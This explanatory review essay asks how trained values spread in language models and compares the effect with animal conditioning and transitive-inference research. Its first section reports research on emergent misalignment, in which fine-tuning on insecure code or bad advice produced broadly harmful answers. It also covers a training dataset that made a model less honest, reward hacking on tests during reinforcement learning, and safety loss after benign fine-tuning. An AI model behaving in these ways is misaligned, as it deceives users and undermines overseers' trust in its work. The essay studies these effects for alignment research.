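# How learned value associations combine and spread in trained models

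## What it means for a learned value to spread

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. When developers train a model to favour or avoid one thing, it often starts to treat other things differently too, including things the training never mentioned. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and it prompted most of the current research on how training in one area changes behaviour in another.

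Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. Related effects have also appeared outside the laboratory. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a dataset of business skills that the AI company Anthropic used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to make the model less honest. Researchers disagree about what connects the training to these changes. One possible explanation comes from psychology. Animals can come to value a signal that never arrived together with food if they have learned to connect it with another signal that did. Values in a language model might spread through learned associations in the same way, or the resemblance might be superficial.

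### Terms

An association is a learned link between two things, so that encountering or thinking of one makes the other more likely to come to mind or to appear. The word "thunder" brings lightning to mind for most people. In a language model, the same word raises the probability of "lightning" in the text that follows.

A model's value is a stable tendency to favour or avoid something, shown in its choices and answers. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use a narrower sense from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who defined a value as a standard that guides action and shows most clearly when it is challenged. They therefore measure values with scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model can take only one. Honesty is a value in both senses, while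 a steady preference for one firm's products is a value only in the wider sense. The wider sense is more useful for studying how likes and dislikes spread.

Spread is a change in a value that training did not target, caused by training on another value. Ye and colleagues call much the same thing "side effects", and Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) call it "spillover" in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. Both parts of the definition are hard to apply in practice. It is not always clear what training targeted. Hunter and colleagues concede that some of the traits they measure, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are inherently related, so it is not very surprising when training on one changes the other. To show that training on one value caused the change in another, an experimenter also needs a comparison with models that had different training,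 because a before-and-after measurement includes the general effects of fine-tuning.

If one thing, A, has a learned link to another, B, and B has value, then B is the bridge item through which value might reach A.

### How developers train a language model

A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps. Training happens in stages, which differ in the text they use and in what counts as an improvement.

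Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts how a document continues from its beginning, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. The model learns many facts this way, along with links between them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that it also learns many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread well depends on tracking what the people in it believe and want.

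Some developers add a stage of synthetic-document training, in which they generate articles or reports that describe facts or principles and train the model on them as plain text, much as in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares such documents, written to encourage concern for animals, with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. The documents supplied about 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) bearing on compassion, while the pairs supplied only 0.19 million because training on them counted only the assistant's short answers. An advantage for documents could therefore come partly from quantity. It is better established that training on statements can change a model's behavior at all. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which the training text stated, in many paraphrases, that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model had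 seen no examples of this, but it wrote German when told to respond as Pangolin.

Supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, uses prompts with ready-made responses and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those responses. Fine-tuning in general means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. This dataset can be very small. Hunter and colleagues used 50 demonstrations for each trait, and Ye and colleagues used about 150 prompt-response pairs.

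Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse. An older method first trains a separate reward model to imitate human judgements, then trains the language model using its scores. For each of 49 values, Liu and colleagues collected 4,000 pairs in which one response clearly served that value better, so that they could train each value separately with DPO.

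In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for bad advice also produced emergent misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written example and could hardly have supplied a whole pattern of harmful behaviour, so they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model.

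All training after pretraining is usually called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model that is good at predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, would say.

### The Veldan example

Suppose a firm called Veldan sponsors a festival. Both are fictional, so pretraining has not taught the model to favor or disfavor either. Developers first train the model on news items that mention the sponsorship in neutral terms. They then make two copies and fine-tune one to praise the festival and the other to disparage it, using no examples that name Veldan. Finally, they ask both copies about the firm, such as whether it is trustworthy or whether a customer should choose it over a rival.

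The festival is the bridge item. If the copy that learned to disparage the festival now rates Veldan lower than the other copy does, a value has spread. The developers could also teach the model to judge the festival before telling it about the sponsorship. A change in the model's view of Veldan has at least four possible explanations.

### Four accounts of the change

On the chain account, Veldan's value falls because the model links the firm to the festival, whose value has fallen. Veldan's value should therefore fall in one copy and rise in the other, while the value of a rival firm with no tie to the festival should stay the same. If the news items had named the rival as sponsor, the rival's value should have changed instead. The firm and the festival need not be similar. The account does not specify how the link changes Veldan's value. When asked about Veldan, the model might retrieve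 the festival and judge the firm by it, or the fine-tuning might have changed the weights so that Veldan has a low value of its own. Research on language models has mostly considered other explanations. Ye and colleagues list persona selection, ordinary learning from data and the geometry of model internals as the proposed explanations for side effects, but do not include a chain of associations.

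The persona account starts from the characters that a model learns in pretraining. A persona, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it, is the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. According to Marks and colleagues, the way to foresee the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt; training then makes the Assistant more like that character, with all that goes with it. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably not a well-meaning expert, so the model's other answers turn harmful as well. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, stresses a control from the original study that fits this reading: when the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course, most of the broad harm disappeared.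 The code had hardly changed, but its implied author had. (In Nadaf's own, smaller model the teaching version did no less harm than the other, so the control does not work everywhere.)

On the persona account, the effect on Veldan depends on what kind of character the examples suggest. If they read like the work of a sour reviewer, the model's answers should turn sour about Veldan, its rival and much else, and the sponsorship makes no difference. If they read like the work of a fair critic with good reasons, its answers on other subjects need not change much. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that one default persona influences a model's behaviour under every instruction. Training that alters the default would then spread widely, while training under an instruction to play a role far from the default would tend to affect only that role. A model trained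 to disparage the festival while told to write as a bad-tempered columnist might stay civil the rest of the time. Hunter and colleagues think the persona account points in the right direction but is far from complete. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the same trait had different side effects, which a change of character does not by itself explain.

On the overlap account, a value spreads to whatever the model represents similarly to the training data, and character plays no part. Similarity here means closeness between activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the training questions before fine-tuning. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be,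 with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general switch to an evil character. That inference is less secure than the correlation, because a role that a model plays on instruction may differ from a character that training has shifted, and the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 among the four models they tested under instruction.

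On the overlap account, the disparaging examples should most reduce the value the model assigns to another festival with a different sponsor, because questions about that festival look most like the training data. Veldan's value might not change at all. However, news items that repeatedly mention Veldan and the original festival together may make their representations in the model's activations more similar, in which case the overlap account predicts a fall for Veldan, as the chain account does. The second festival is the better test, because the chain account predicts no fall for it unless the model happens to link the two festivals in some other way.

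The remaining possibility is that no value has spread and the model shows only unspecific disturbance, meaning change that any fine-tuning of that kind would cause, such as incoherence or a new readiness to state opinions. Hunter and colleagues tested for this by training models on datasets that resembled their others but targeted no particular trait, and the models' traits still changed. They also found that the average effect of training on other traits, which they call drift, predicted the side effects of a given run of supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58. In one model, the drift pointed back towards the pretrained version, as though fine-tuning had undone part of the post-training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats a similar effect as forgetting: after fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, attempts to extract harmful answers from two models succeeded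 more often. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer questionnaires repeatedly while playing various characters. The stability of the answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so the security flaws did not cause much of the damage.

A model that used to decline to rate firms might begin to rate them bluntly after fine-tuning on any opinionated text. Its verdict on Veldan would then look like a new dislike, even though its verdict on the rival had changed just as much. Training two copies in opposite directions guards against this mistake, because a shift that appears equally in both cannot come from the learned value of the festival. A real change in the model's view of Veldan could have several of these causes at once.

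### Why the choice of account matters

Each account implies a different place for a developer to look for unintended values and a different way to address them. Developers need this guidance because the effects of training data are hard to predict by reading it. Ye and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers who read a dataset could predict a behaviour it would induce only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

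If values spread along chains of association, the developer should list what the model links to the festival and test those things, and might protect Veldan by adding training examples that treat the firm on its own merits. Softening the tone of the disparaging examples would help little. On the persona account, tone matters a great deal, because the remedy is to change what the examples imply about the character who produced them. Marks and colleagues give the example of prompts that openly request insecure code. Writing the code then suggests obedience instead of malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear. Zhao and colleagues instead add a penalty during training for moving away from a reference persona. In their reinforcement learning runs, it cut reward hacking (gaming the tests on a task without solving it) from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. Such a penalty might well help whatever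 the reason for the spread, so its success is weaker evidence for the persona account than it first appears.

If the overlap account is right, it makes sense to measure how close the training data are to whatever needs protection, and to alter the data before training to increase that distance. Li and colleagues found that recasting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. These steps don't address unspecific disturbance, for which the useful measures are a control run on neutral data, methods that limit forgetting, and new safety tests after every fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests even when the data look benign.

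Researchers who study animal learning have long had to separate explanations of this kind, and two of their tested designs can be applied to Veldan with little change. In the first, the experimenter presents the same two signals together to one group of animals and apart to another, so that only the link differs. In the second, the experimenter later changes the value of the bridge item and checks whether the other signal's value changes too.

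A matching result would still not prove that animals and language models share a mechanism. An animal learns from what happens to it, but a language model learns largely from human writing, which includes many accounts of sponsors who suffer because of the events they pay for. A model could lower its rating of Veldan simply by following the usual pattern of those accounts.

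## Conditioning experiments on value acquired indirectly

An animal can learn the value of a signal that comes with something that already matters to it. In first-order conditioning, an experimenter follows a signal, such as a light, with food or a mild electric shock. The light means little to the animal at first. After some pairings, a hungry rat goes to the food cup when the light comes on, and a rat that has received shocks freezes, stopping all movement except breathing. Experimenters use responses like these to measure the value the light has gained.

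Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who began this research, also observed indirect learning. As Honey and Dwyer (2021) recount in *Higher-Order Conditioning*, Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a light that came with food. Pavlov then paired a tone with the light, and the dogs came to salivate at the tone as well. This is second-order conditioning, and the light is the bridge item.

In sensory preconditioning, the two phases come in the opposite order. The animal first experiences the tone and the light together, while neither has any value, and later experiences the light with food or shock. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) trace the effect to a 1926 report by Prokofiev and Zeliony, and its name to W. J. Brogden's 1939 experiments, in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*. Researchers have since reproduced these kinds of indirect learning in species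 from fruit flies and goldfish to monkeys and people. Training follows the order of sensory preconditioning when a language model learns about Veldan's sponsorship before it learns to disparage the festival.

In the table below, A is the signal that is never paired with the shock, B is the bridge item, and an arrow means that the second event immediately follows the first.

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Test |
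|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | B → shock | A → B | A alone |
| Control: no link between A and B | B → shock | A and B at separate times | A alone |
| Control: B has no value | B and shock at separate times | A → B | A alone |
| Sensory preconditioning | A → B | B → shock | A alone |
| Control: no link between A and B | A and B at separate times | B → shock | A alone |
| Control: B has no value | A → B | B and shock at separate times | A alone |

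### Ruling out similarity and arousal

An animal may respond to A even if no value passed through B. The two signals may resemble each other, so fear of one extends to the other, an effect psychologists call generalization. The shocks may also have left the animal ready to freeze at anything.

Wong, Westbrook and Holmes (2019), in *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, ran all three groups of the sensory preconditioning design with 45 rats. On one day, the rats received eight presentations of a 30-second sound and eight of a 10-second light. On the next, they received four presentations of the light and four shocks. For 13 rats, the light began as the sound ended, and the shock came at the end of the light. Another 16 received the sound and the light at separate times, and the remaining 16 received the light and the shock at separate times. The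 sound and the light swapped roles for half of each group, so that the result could not be due to a peculiarity of either one.

When the sound later played alone, the rats with both sets of pairings froze roughly 13 percentage points more than the others. The two control groups did not differ. Generalization would also have caused fear of the sound in the rats that had the sound and light at separate times, since their light still came with shock. General arousal would have appeared in both control groups, because every rat had received the same number of shocks.

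Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla used the matching design for second-order conditioning with food. *SSCC TD*, a paper that simulates their experiment on a computer, describes three groups. The first group received a light paired with food pellets 84 times, then a click paired with the light 16 times. The second had the same first phase but then received the click and the light separately. The third received the light and the food separately, then the click paired with the light.

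Such controls can change an experiment's conclusions. In *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* (2024), fruit-fly larvae that smelled a new odor together with one previously paired with sugar later liked the new odor better than larvae that smelled the two separately, a result consistent with second-order conditioning. But the same difference appeared in larvae whose earlier training had given them no chance to connect the familiar odor with sugar, so the reward had not caused it.

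A similar problem affects an early experiment with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Rats given the drug before second-order training feared A more than untreated rats did. However, *The Opioid Receptor Antagonist Naloxone Enhances First-Order Fear Conditioning, Second-Order Fear Conditioning* (2021) points out that the untreated rats feared A no more than the unpaired controls did. The drug may simply have widened generalization from B to A.

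### The revaluation test

Controls can show that A gained its value through B, but not whether A's value still depends on B. Rizley and Rescorla addressed this question in 1972 with a revaluation test. After rats had learned to fear A, the researchers repeatedly presented B without the shock until the fear of B faded (extinction), then tested A. According to Gostolupce and colleagues, fear of A fell after sensory preconditioning but stayed intact after second-order conditioning. Holland and Rescorla found similar results with food, as did Archer and Sjödén with signals for illness.

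An experimenter can also leave B alone and change the value of the food. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes a second-order experiment in which the food lost its value because the animals had eaten their fill or by other means, such as a drug that causes illness. The animals stopped responding to B but went on responding to A. Gostolupce and colleagues report that after sensory preconditioning, by contrast, devaluing the food reduces the response to A.

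After sensory preconditioning, a rat's response to A seems to depend on what the rat currently expects from B. After second-order conditioning, A typically has its own value, which remains when B and even the food have lost theirs. Gostolupce and colleagues conclude that A becomes linked to the motivational state, such as fear, that B aroused when the two were paired. They reach this conclusion partly by elimination. Extinguishing B should weaken the response if it depends on a link from A to B, and devaluing the food should weaken it if it depends on a link from A to the food, but typically neither does.

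That leaves the possibility that the animal merely transfers B's response to A. Holland tested this in 1977 with rats, which tend to jerk their heads at a sound that signals food and rear up at a light that signals food. After second-order training, when A was a sound, it produced mainly head jerks whether B was a light or another sound, so the rats had not simply copied the response to B. Recordings in mice also fit the motivational reading. In *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning*, Park, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that certain brain cells that react to painful events responded to both A and B after training.

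Animals do form some link from A to B. A sound paired with a light can come to produce a little rearing, and Gostolupce and colleagues report that this rearing disappears when the light is extinguished, while head jerks and visits to the food cup continue. So one animal may have both a working link from A to B and a value for A that no longer depends on that link. A revaluation test can therefore show whether A's value still depends on B, but a value that stays the same when B's changes may still have come from B originally.

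Both procedures have exceptions to the usual pattern. Extinguishing B does weaken A after second-order conditioning if the experimenter presented A and B at the same time, or if both are perceived through the same sense. In one experiment, pigeons learned that a white light on a pecking key signalled grain, and then learned to peck at a blue light that preceded it. Extinguishing their response to the white light disrupted their pecking at the blue. *The Basolateral Amygdala* (2023) also suggests that a chain of associations may operate when both signals are perceived through the same sense.

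Honey and Dwyer cite sensory preconditioning experiments by Ward-Robinson and Hall in which A kept its value after the extinction of B. They doubt that such results refute a chain in which A gets its value through B. The B that an animal recalls when it hears A may differ from the B it sees, much as a faint light differs from a bright one. Extinction acts mostly on the B the animal sees, so the recalled B could still give A its value.

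Experiments with a delay lend this idea some support. A gap between B and the shock or food normally weakens the response to B. If A were linked to the shock or food by a simple chain through B, the gap should weaken the response to A as well, but in several experiments it strengthened it. After a gap, only a fading trace of B remains when the food or shock arrives. Honey and Dwyer suggest that this trace resembles the recalled B more closely than the visible B does.

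The evidence from people is less consistent. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* (2021) reviews two studies in which sweating responses to A appeared despite the extinction of B, but neither had a comparison group without extinction, so extinction may still have weakened the responses. A better-controlled study found that extinguishing B did not change people's judgements of what A would cause. Another found that it weakened the effect of A, though the study's unusual scoring makes the result hard to compare with the others.

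### Two routes in sensory preconditioning

When a rat freezes at a sound that was paired with a light but never with shock, the sound may be reminding it of the light, which then reminds it of the shock. Alternatively, the light may have reminded the rat of the sound earlier, while the light was being followed by shock, so that the rat linked the remembered sound directly to the shock. This second process, called mediated learning, changes the value of the sound before the rat hears it again.

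Animals can learn about something that they only recall and that is not present. *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning* (Ioannidou, Busquets-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes Holland's experiments from the early 1980s, in which a tone or light first accompanied a flavored liquid and later came before illness. The animals developed an aversion to the flavor, although it was absent when they fell ill.

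Wong and colleagues tested which process produces sensory preconditioning in rats, whose perirhinal cortex stores the link between sound and light and whose basolateral amygdala stores the link between light and shock. In their 2019 experiments, they silenced the perirhinal cortex with a local anaesthetic, either just before or just after the light–shock pairings. The rats still feared the light, but they froze no more during the sound than in silence. If rats chain the two links together at test, these rats should still have feared the sound, because they had learned the sound–light link a day earlier and the light–shock link normally. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the perirhinal cortex may hold a second copy of the light–shock link, and that chaining might depend on that copy.

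A larger set of experiments showed that the answer depends on how many times the sound and the light are paired. In *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave rats either 8 sound–light pairings in a day or 32 over four days. They then either blocked receptors needed for learning in the perirhinal cortex or cut off its communication with the amygdala. To cut off communication, they damaged the perirhinal cortex on one side of the brain and temporarily silenced the amygdala on the other, so neither side had both regions working. Control rats had both interventions on the same side, which left the other side intact.

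| Interference | Fear of A after 8 pairings | Fear of A after 32 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Block perirhinal receptors while B is trained | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Disconnect the two regions while B is trained | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Disconnect the two regions when A is tested | Unchanged | Reduced |

Fear of B stayed intact throughout. The groups were small, with 8 to 12 rats each, but the crossed pattern is hard to explain as general damage. It suggests mediated learning after a few pairings and a chain at test after many. Wong and colleagues think that longer training teaches rats the order of events, so the sound still brings the light to mind, but the light, which nothing has followed, no longer brings back the sound. They propose testing this by reversing the order of the pairings, which should preserve mediated learning. Leir and Gardner (2025) note in *Integrating past experiences*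 that it remains unclear why the amount of training matters.

If both routes exist, the mixed revaluation results are less surprising. If the response to A depends on a chain through B to the shock at test, extinguishing B should reduce it. Mediated learning gives A its own link to the shock, which could survive the extinction of B. But repeatedly presenting B without shock might also bring A to mind and weaken that link.

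The two procedures also appear to differ in whether rats will work for the signal, which matters for calling the result a value. A rat may visit the food cup when it hears a signal without being willing to work for that signal. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) tested whether rats would press a lever that produced the signal alone. The rats would not work for a preconditioned signal, though they would for a signal paired directly with reward. To check whether the extra step between A and the food explained this, the researchers reversed the phases. For four days, rats received 12 presentations a day of B followed by two sucrose pellets, and only then learned that A came before B. These rats did press the lever for A. In that experiment, at least, sensory preconditioning let rats use A to predict food without giving A value of its own.

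Sensory preconditioning and second-order conditioning also differ in brain studies. *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* (Fournier, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which damage to the retrosplenial cortex, a region that helps connect neutral events, abolished sensory preconditioning. The one study of second-order conditioning found no impairment, but it used successive signals and long training with B, both of which tend to favor a link between A and a response over a link between A and B. Simultaneous signals might give a different result.

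### What strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect

The number of pairings needed varies widely with the task. Gostolupce and colleagues report that four successive pairings of A and B are enough for second-order fear, and eight for sensory preconditioning with fear. Conditioning with food usually takes more. Second-order experiments with food have used 40 pairings over four days in rats and 100 over ten days in pigeons. Sensory preconditioning has taken 200 pairings in pigeons, but only 12 in some experiments with rats. When the outcome is illness, a single pairing of a taste with a place can produce either effect if the illness is severe.

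More pairings of A and B do not always strengthen second-order conditioning, because each one also shows the animal that B comes without its usual outcome when A is present. The animal may eventually treat A as a signal that no food or shock is coming, which researchers call conditioned inhibition. Gostolupce and colleagues cite an experiment with thirsty rats, which stop licking when they hear a signal of danger. When A and B were presented simultaneously, 20 pairings already favored inhibition over fear. After 100 pairings, A had become an inhibitor whether the signals were simultaneous or successive.

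The reversal can happen gradually within the same animals. Busquets-Garcia and Holmes (2022), in *Higher-Order Conditioning*, summarize work by Muñiz-Diez and colleagues in which A first produced a response, which then disappeared over several sessions. By the end, A passed a retardation test, meaning that the animals were unusually slow to learn that A predicted reward. This indicates that A had acquired negative value, since a neutral signal would not slow learning. Experimenters who test only after long training could therefore miss an earlier positive effect, or find a negative one.

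In sensory preconditioning, B has not yet been paired with an outcome during the A–B pairings, so the same problem does not arise. The evidence on long training still conflicts. Wong and colleagues found a stronger effect after 32 pairings than after 8, but Ioannidou and colleagues cite experiments in which prolonged pairing abolished the response to A. They suggest that animals first treat A and B as a unit and later learn to tell them apart. Long training may remove mediated learning in both cases, and the results may differ depending on whether a chain at test replaces it.

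The timing of A and B affects what is learned as well as how strongly. Presenting them together generally produces stronger sensory preconditioning than presenting them one after the other. For second-order conditioning, Rescorla found similar levels of responding with both arrangements, but responding to A depended on B only when the two had been presented together. In some cases, sensory preconditioning has also worked with B presented before A. Honey and Dwyer explain this by proposing that links form in both directions, so A can still bring B to mind.

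Similarity between A and B speeds up learning. Gostolupce and colleagues describe pigeon experiments in which second-order conditioning was faster when both signals were colors or both were lines than when one was a color and the other a line. In another experiment, a colorless triangle gained value more readily from a red triangle than from a red square. Judging by the controls, generalization alone did not produce the first result. Both the chain account and the overlap account are therefore compatible with values spreading further between similar things.

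Second-order conditioning also varies between individuals. Pavlov described second-order responses as "in most cases very weak" and found them clearly only in some dogs, which he thought had weak nervous systems. Honey and Dwyer attribute such differences to how intensely each animal perceives the signals and the outcome, which in their model affects both what it learns and how it responds. A group average can therefore hide the fact that some animals show a strong effect and others show none. In people, second-order conditioning has been difficult to obtain, and Busquets-Garcia and Holmes list a reliable procedure for humans among the field's main needs.

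### Chains of more than two links

Pavlov also tried to extend the chain by pairing a new signal with A. He could get no further than the second order with food, but using electric shock he obtained a third-order response in dogs, though not a fourth. Later research has mostly studied two links, so it provides little basis for estimating how quickly responses generally weaken over longer chains.

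Some loss appears even at the first indirect step. In the 2019 experiment by Wong and colleagues, pairing the light with shock raised freezing at the light by about 49 percentage points over the unpaired group, compared with the 13-point effect for the sound. The two figures come from different comparisons and from signals of different lengths, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Honey and Dwyer set out a common assumption that the strength of a chain equals the product of the strengths of its links. Two links at 0.8 of full strength would give 0.64, and three would give 0.51. On that assumption, a chain weakens quickly as it gets longer unless every link is strong, though inhibition could weaken it faster still.

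### Surprise and the role of dopamine

An animal learns little about a signal when it can already predict what follows. If a tone reliably predicts shock and an experimenter then adds a light, the light gains little value because the animal already expects the shock. This effect, called blocking, suggests that the signals present share an error term, which is the difference between what happens and what they jointly predict.

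Todd and Holmes (2022), in *How common is a common error term?*, review the few experiments that look for the same rule in indirect learning. In one, by Leyland and Mackintosh, pigeons learned more slowly about a white light when the stimulus presented with it already had second-order value. An unpublished dissertation by Bombace reports similar effects in rats. When the rats feared a noise because it had been paired directly with shock, they showed less second-order learning about a light presented with it. When they feared the noise only through second-order conditioning, they showed less first-order learning about the light. Value that A gains through B can therefore affect later learning in the same way as value gained directly. The two kinds of value may share a feeling of fear or a tendency to respond, since A need not predict the shock itself.

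Blocking also seems to occur between neutral signals. Sharpe and colleagues taught rats that a visual signal came before a target sound, then added a second sound to the visual signal. The second sound was redundant because the rats could already predict the target sound. Once the target sound had come to signal food, the rats responded less to the redundant sound than to a comparison sound that had accompanied an unfamiliar visual signal. Todd and Holmes accept this as evidence of a common error term but point out that the result could also arise if the unfamiliar visual signal drew extra attention to the comparison sound.

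Negative value may also spread through links between neutral signals. Espinet and colleagues paired a tone with a noise, except on trials when a light accompanied the tone. They then paired the noise with food. Afterwards, rats were slow to learn that the light signalled food, and the light reduced their response to another food signal. Apparently the light had come to predict the absence of the noise and, through it, the absence of food. Todd and Holmes note that this explanation relies on the untested assumption that suppressing the expectation of a noise also suppresses the expectation of whatever the noise predicts.

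Sharpe and colleagues also tested what dopamine does in this kind of learning. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that researchers usually associate with errors in predicting reward, which are central to temporal-difference learning. They used optogenetics, which controls chosen nerve cells with light, to activate dopamine neurons when the particular sound followed the redundant one. This restored the learning that blocking would otherwise have prevented, although the sound did not yet signal any food. Silencing the neurons during ordinary pairings of neutral signals impaired learning. Ioannidou and colleagues describe midbrain dopamine as both necessary and sufficient for forming such links. Busquets-Garcia and Holmes summarize drug studies in which blocking dopamine receptors also impaired sensory preconditioning, and other work in the same collection attributes a similar role to midbrain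 dopamine in second-order conditioning with food.

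## Transitive choice and the spread of liking in animals and people

An animal can also learn what things are worth by choosing between them. Suppose an experimenter shows a pigeon two coloured keys at a time and gives it grain for pecking the correct one: A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Once the pigeon mostly chooses correctly in these four pairs, the experimenter shows it B and D together for the first time. Psychologists call a preference for B transitive inference because it fits the order A > B > C > D > E, which the pigeon has never seen as a whole.

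Vasconcelos (2008), in *Transitive inference in non-human animals*, explains why the test pairs B with D. Choosing A always brought food and choosing E never did, so an animal could solve any pair containing A or E by remembering this. Choosing B, C or D brought food in one training pair but not in another, and of these three, only B and D had not been shown together in training.

Bryant and Trabasso designed the task in 1971 for children, who learned pairs of coloured rods by trial and error. Even four-year-olds passed once they had firmly memorised the pairs. Squirrel monkeys passed in 1977, and researchers have since tested rats, crows, chimpanzees and many other animals. In a large set of experiments that Vasconcelos reviews, the average preference for B was never below 80%. Accuracy is usually highest for pairs at the ends of the series and pairs whose items are far apart. For instance,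 in the 2024 six-item study *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen*, all four hens reliably chose B over E, but only two chose B over D.

Some animals seem to use the same ability in social situations. Pinyon jays that had watched a stranger dominate a high-ranking member of their group behaved submissively when they later met the stranger.

### Why an animal might choose B

One explanation is that the animal works out the order. It might form something like a mental line from A to E and pick whichever item is nearer to A. Items far apart on the line would be easier to tell apart, which fits the results. Vasconcelos objects that supporters of this view rarely explain how the line forms, or why an animal that has one still makes mistakes.

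Alternatively, each item might acquire a value, or rank, from the animal's own record of rewarded and unrewarded choices. B and D are each rewarded in one training pair and unrewarded in another, but their records differ because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose a pigeon is right 90% of the time on the two end pairs and 75% of the time on the two middle pairs, with 100 trials of each. Choosing B earns it food 75 times and nothing 10 times, while choosing D earns it food 90 times and nothing 25 times. B has the higher ratio of successes to failures (7.5 against 3.6), so a pigeon that followed these ratios would choose B over D without knowing anything about order.

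Von Fersen and colleagues proposed a third explanation, value transfer, in 1991. They suggested that a losing item gains some value from the winner it appears with:

V(loser) = R + a × V(winner)

R is the value an item earns directly, and a is the fraction that transfers. R is set at 2 for an item that always wins, 1 for one that wins half the time and 0 for one that never wins. The last column below uses a = 0.2.

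| Item | Direct value | Appears as loser with | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | 2 |
| B | 1 | A | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | B | 1.28 |
| D | 1 | C | 1.256 |
| E | 0 | D | 0.251 |

B ends up worth more than D because the item B lost to is worth more than the item D lost to. The difference between B and D is a(1 + a)(1 − 2a), which is positive when a is between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, the first four items would all be worth 2 and the preference for B over D would disappear.

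Value transfer matters most for the chain account because it may be a form of second-order conditioning. A bird that glances at the unrewarded key and then at the rewarded one sees one signal followed by another that already predicts food. In 1994, Zentall and Sherburne tested value transfer on its own, using two pairs with no item in common. B was paired with an item that always brought food, and D with an item that brought food half the time. Pigeons preferred B to D, although neither ever brought food.

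Steirn and colleagues then trained pigeons on A over B, A over E, E over C, and C over D. These pairs don't determine whether B or D ranks higher, but B lost only to A, which always won, and the pigeons again preferred B. This second result doesn't rule out ranking, because an animal that ranked every item could place B one step below A and D three steps below A, and would also choose B.

### Extra training on one pair

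Researchers can make reward and order conflict by giving extra practice on D against E. Each correct choice of D earns food, so D's value should rise above B's, although D's place in the order stays the same.

Lazareva and Wasserman (2006), in *Effect of stimulus orderability and reinforcement history on transitive responding in pigeons*, controlled rewards so that the birds should not have chosen B. They chose it anyway, and simulations of two leading reward-based models did not predict this. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, describe the same test with hundreds of consecutive D–E trials. Pigeons given this extra practice preferred B as consistently as those without it, while the simulated learners either fell to chance or began by strongly favouring D. Value transfer also predicts a preference for D.

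These models could still be right if the simulations had the birds' values wrong, so Lazareva and Wasserman (2012), in *Transitive inference in pigeons*, measured the values of B and D separately, for example by how long pigeons kept responding to each after the food stopped. None of their measures correlated with the birds' choices between B and D, before or after the extra practice.

Jensen and colleagues ran a similar test on three macaques and 33 students, using lists of seven items. Each list began with practice on only the last two items, F and G. After 40 such trials the monkeys chose F about 90% of the time, but on the first trial that paired F with an unfamiliar item, they chose F less than half the time. The monkeys had completed many lists that began this way, and had apparently learned that the item rewarded during practice would be the wrong choice against the next item introduced.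 The students, who were new to the task, chose F on about 80% of the first such trials and then quickly corrected themselves. So reward history did affect people's choices, though only for a few trials.

Some animals do rely on reward history. Vasconcelos describes an earlier experiment in which crows with extra D–E practice showed no preference between B and D unless circles of graded size, shown after each choice, had marked the order. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. Pigeons may differ from one another in whether they rely on reward history. According to Drake University's *relational learning* page, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired transitive choice only in pigeons that were not relying on reward values.

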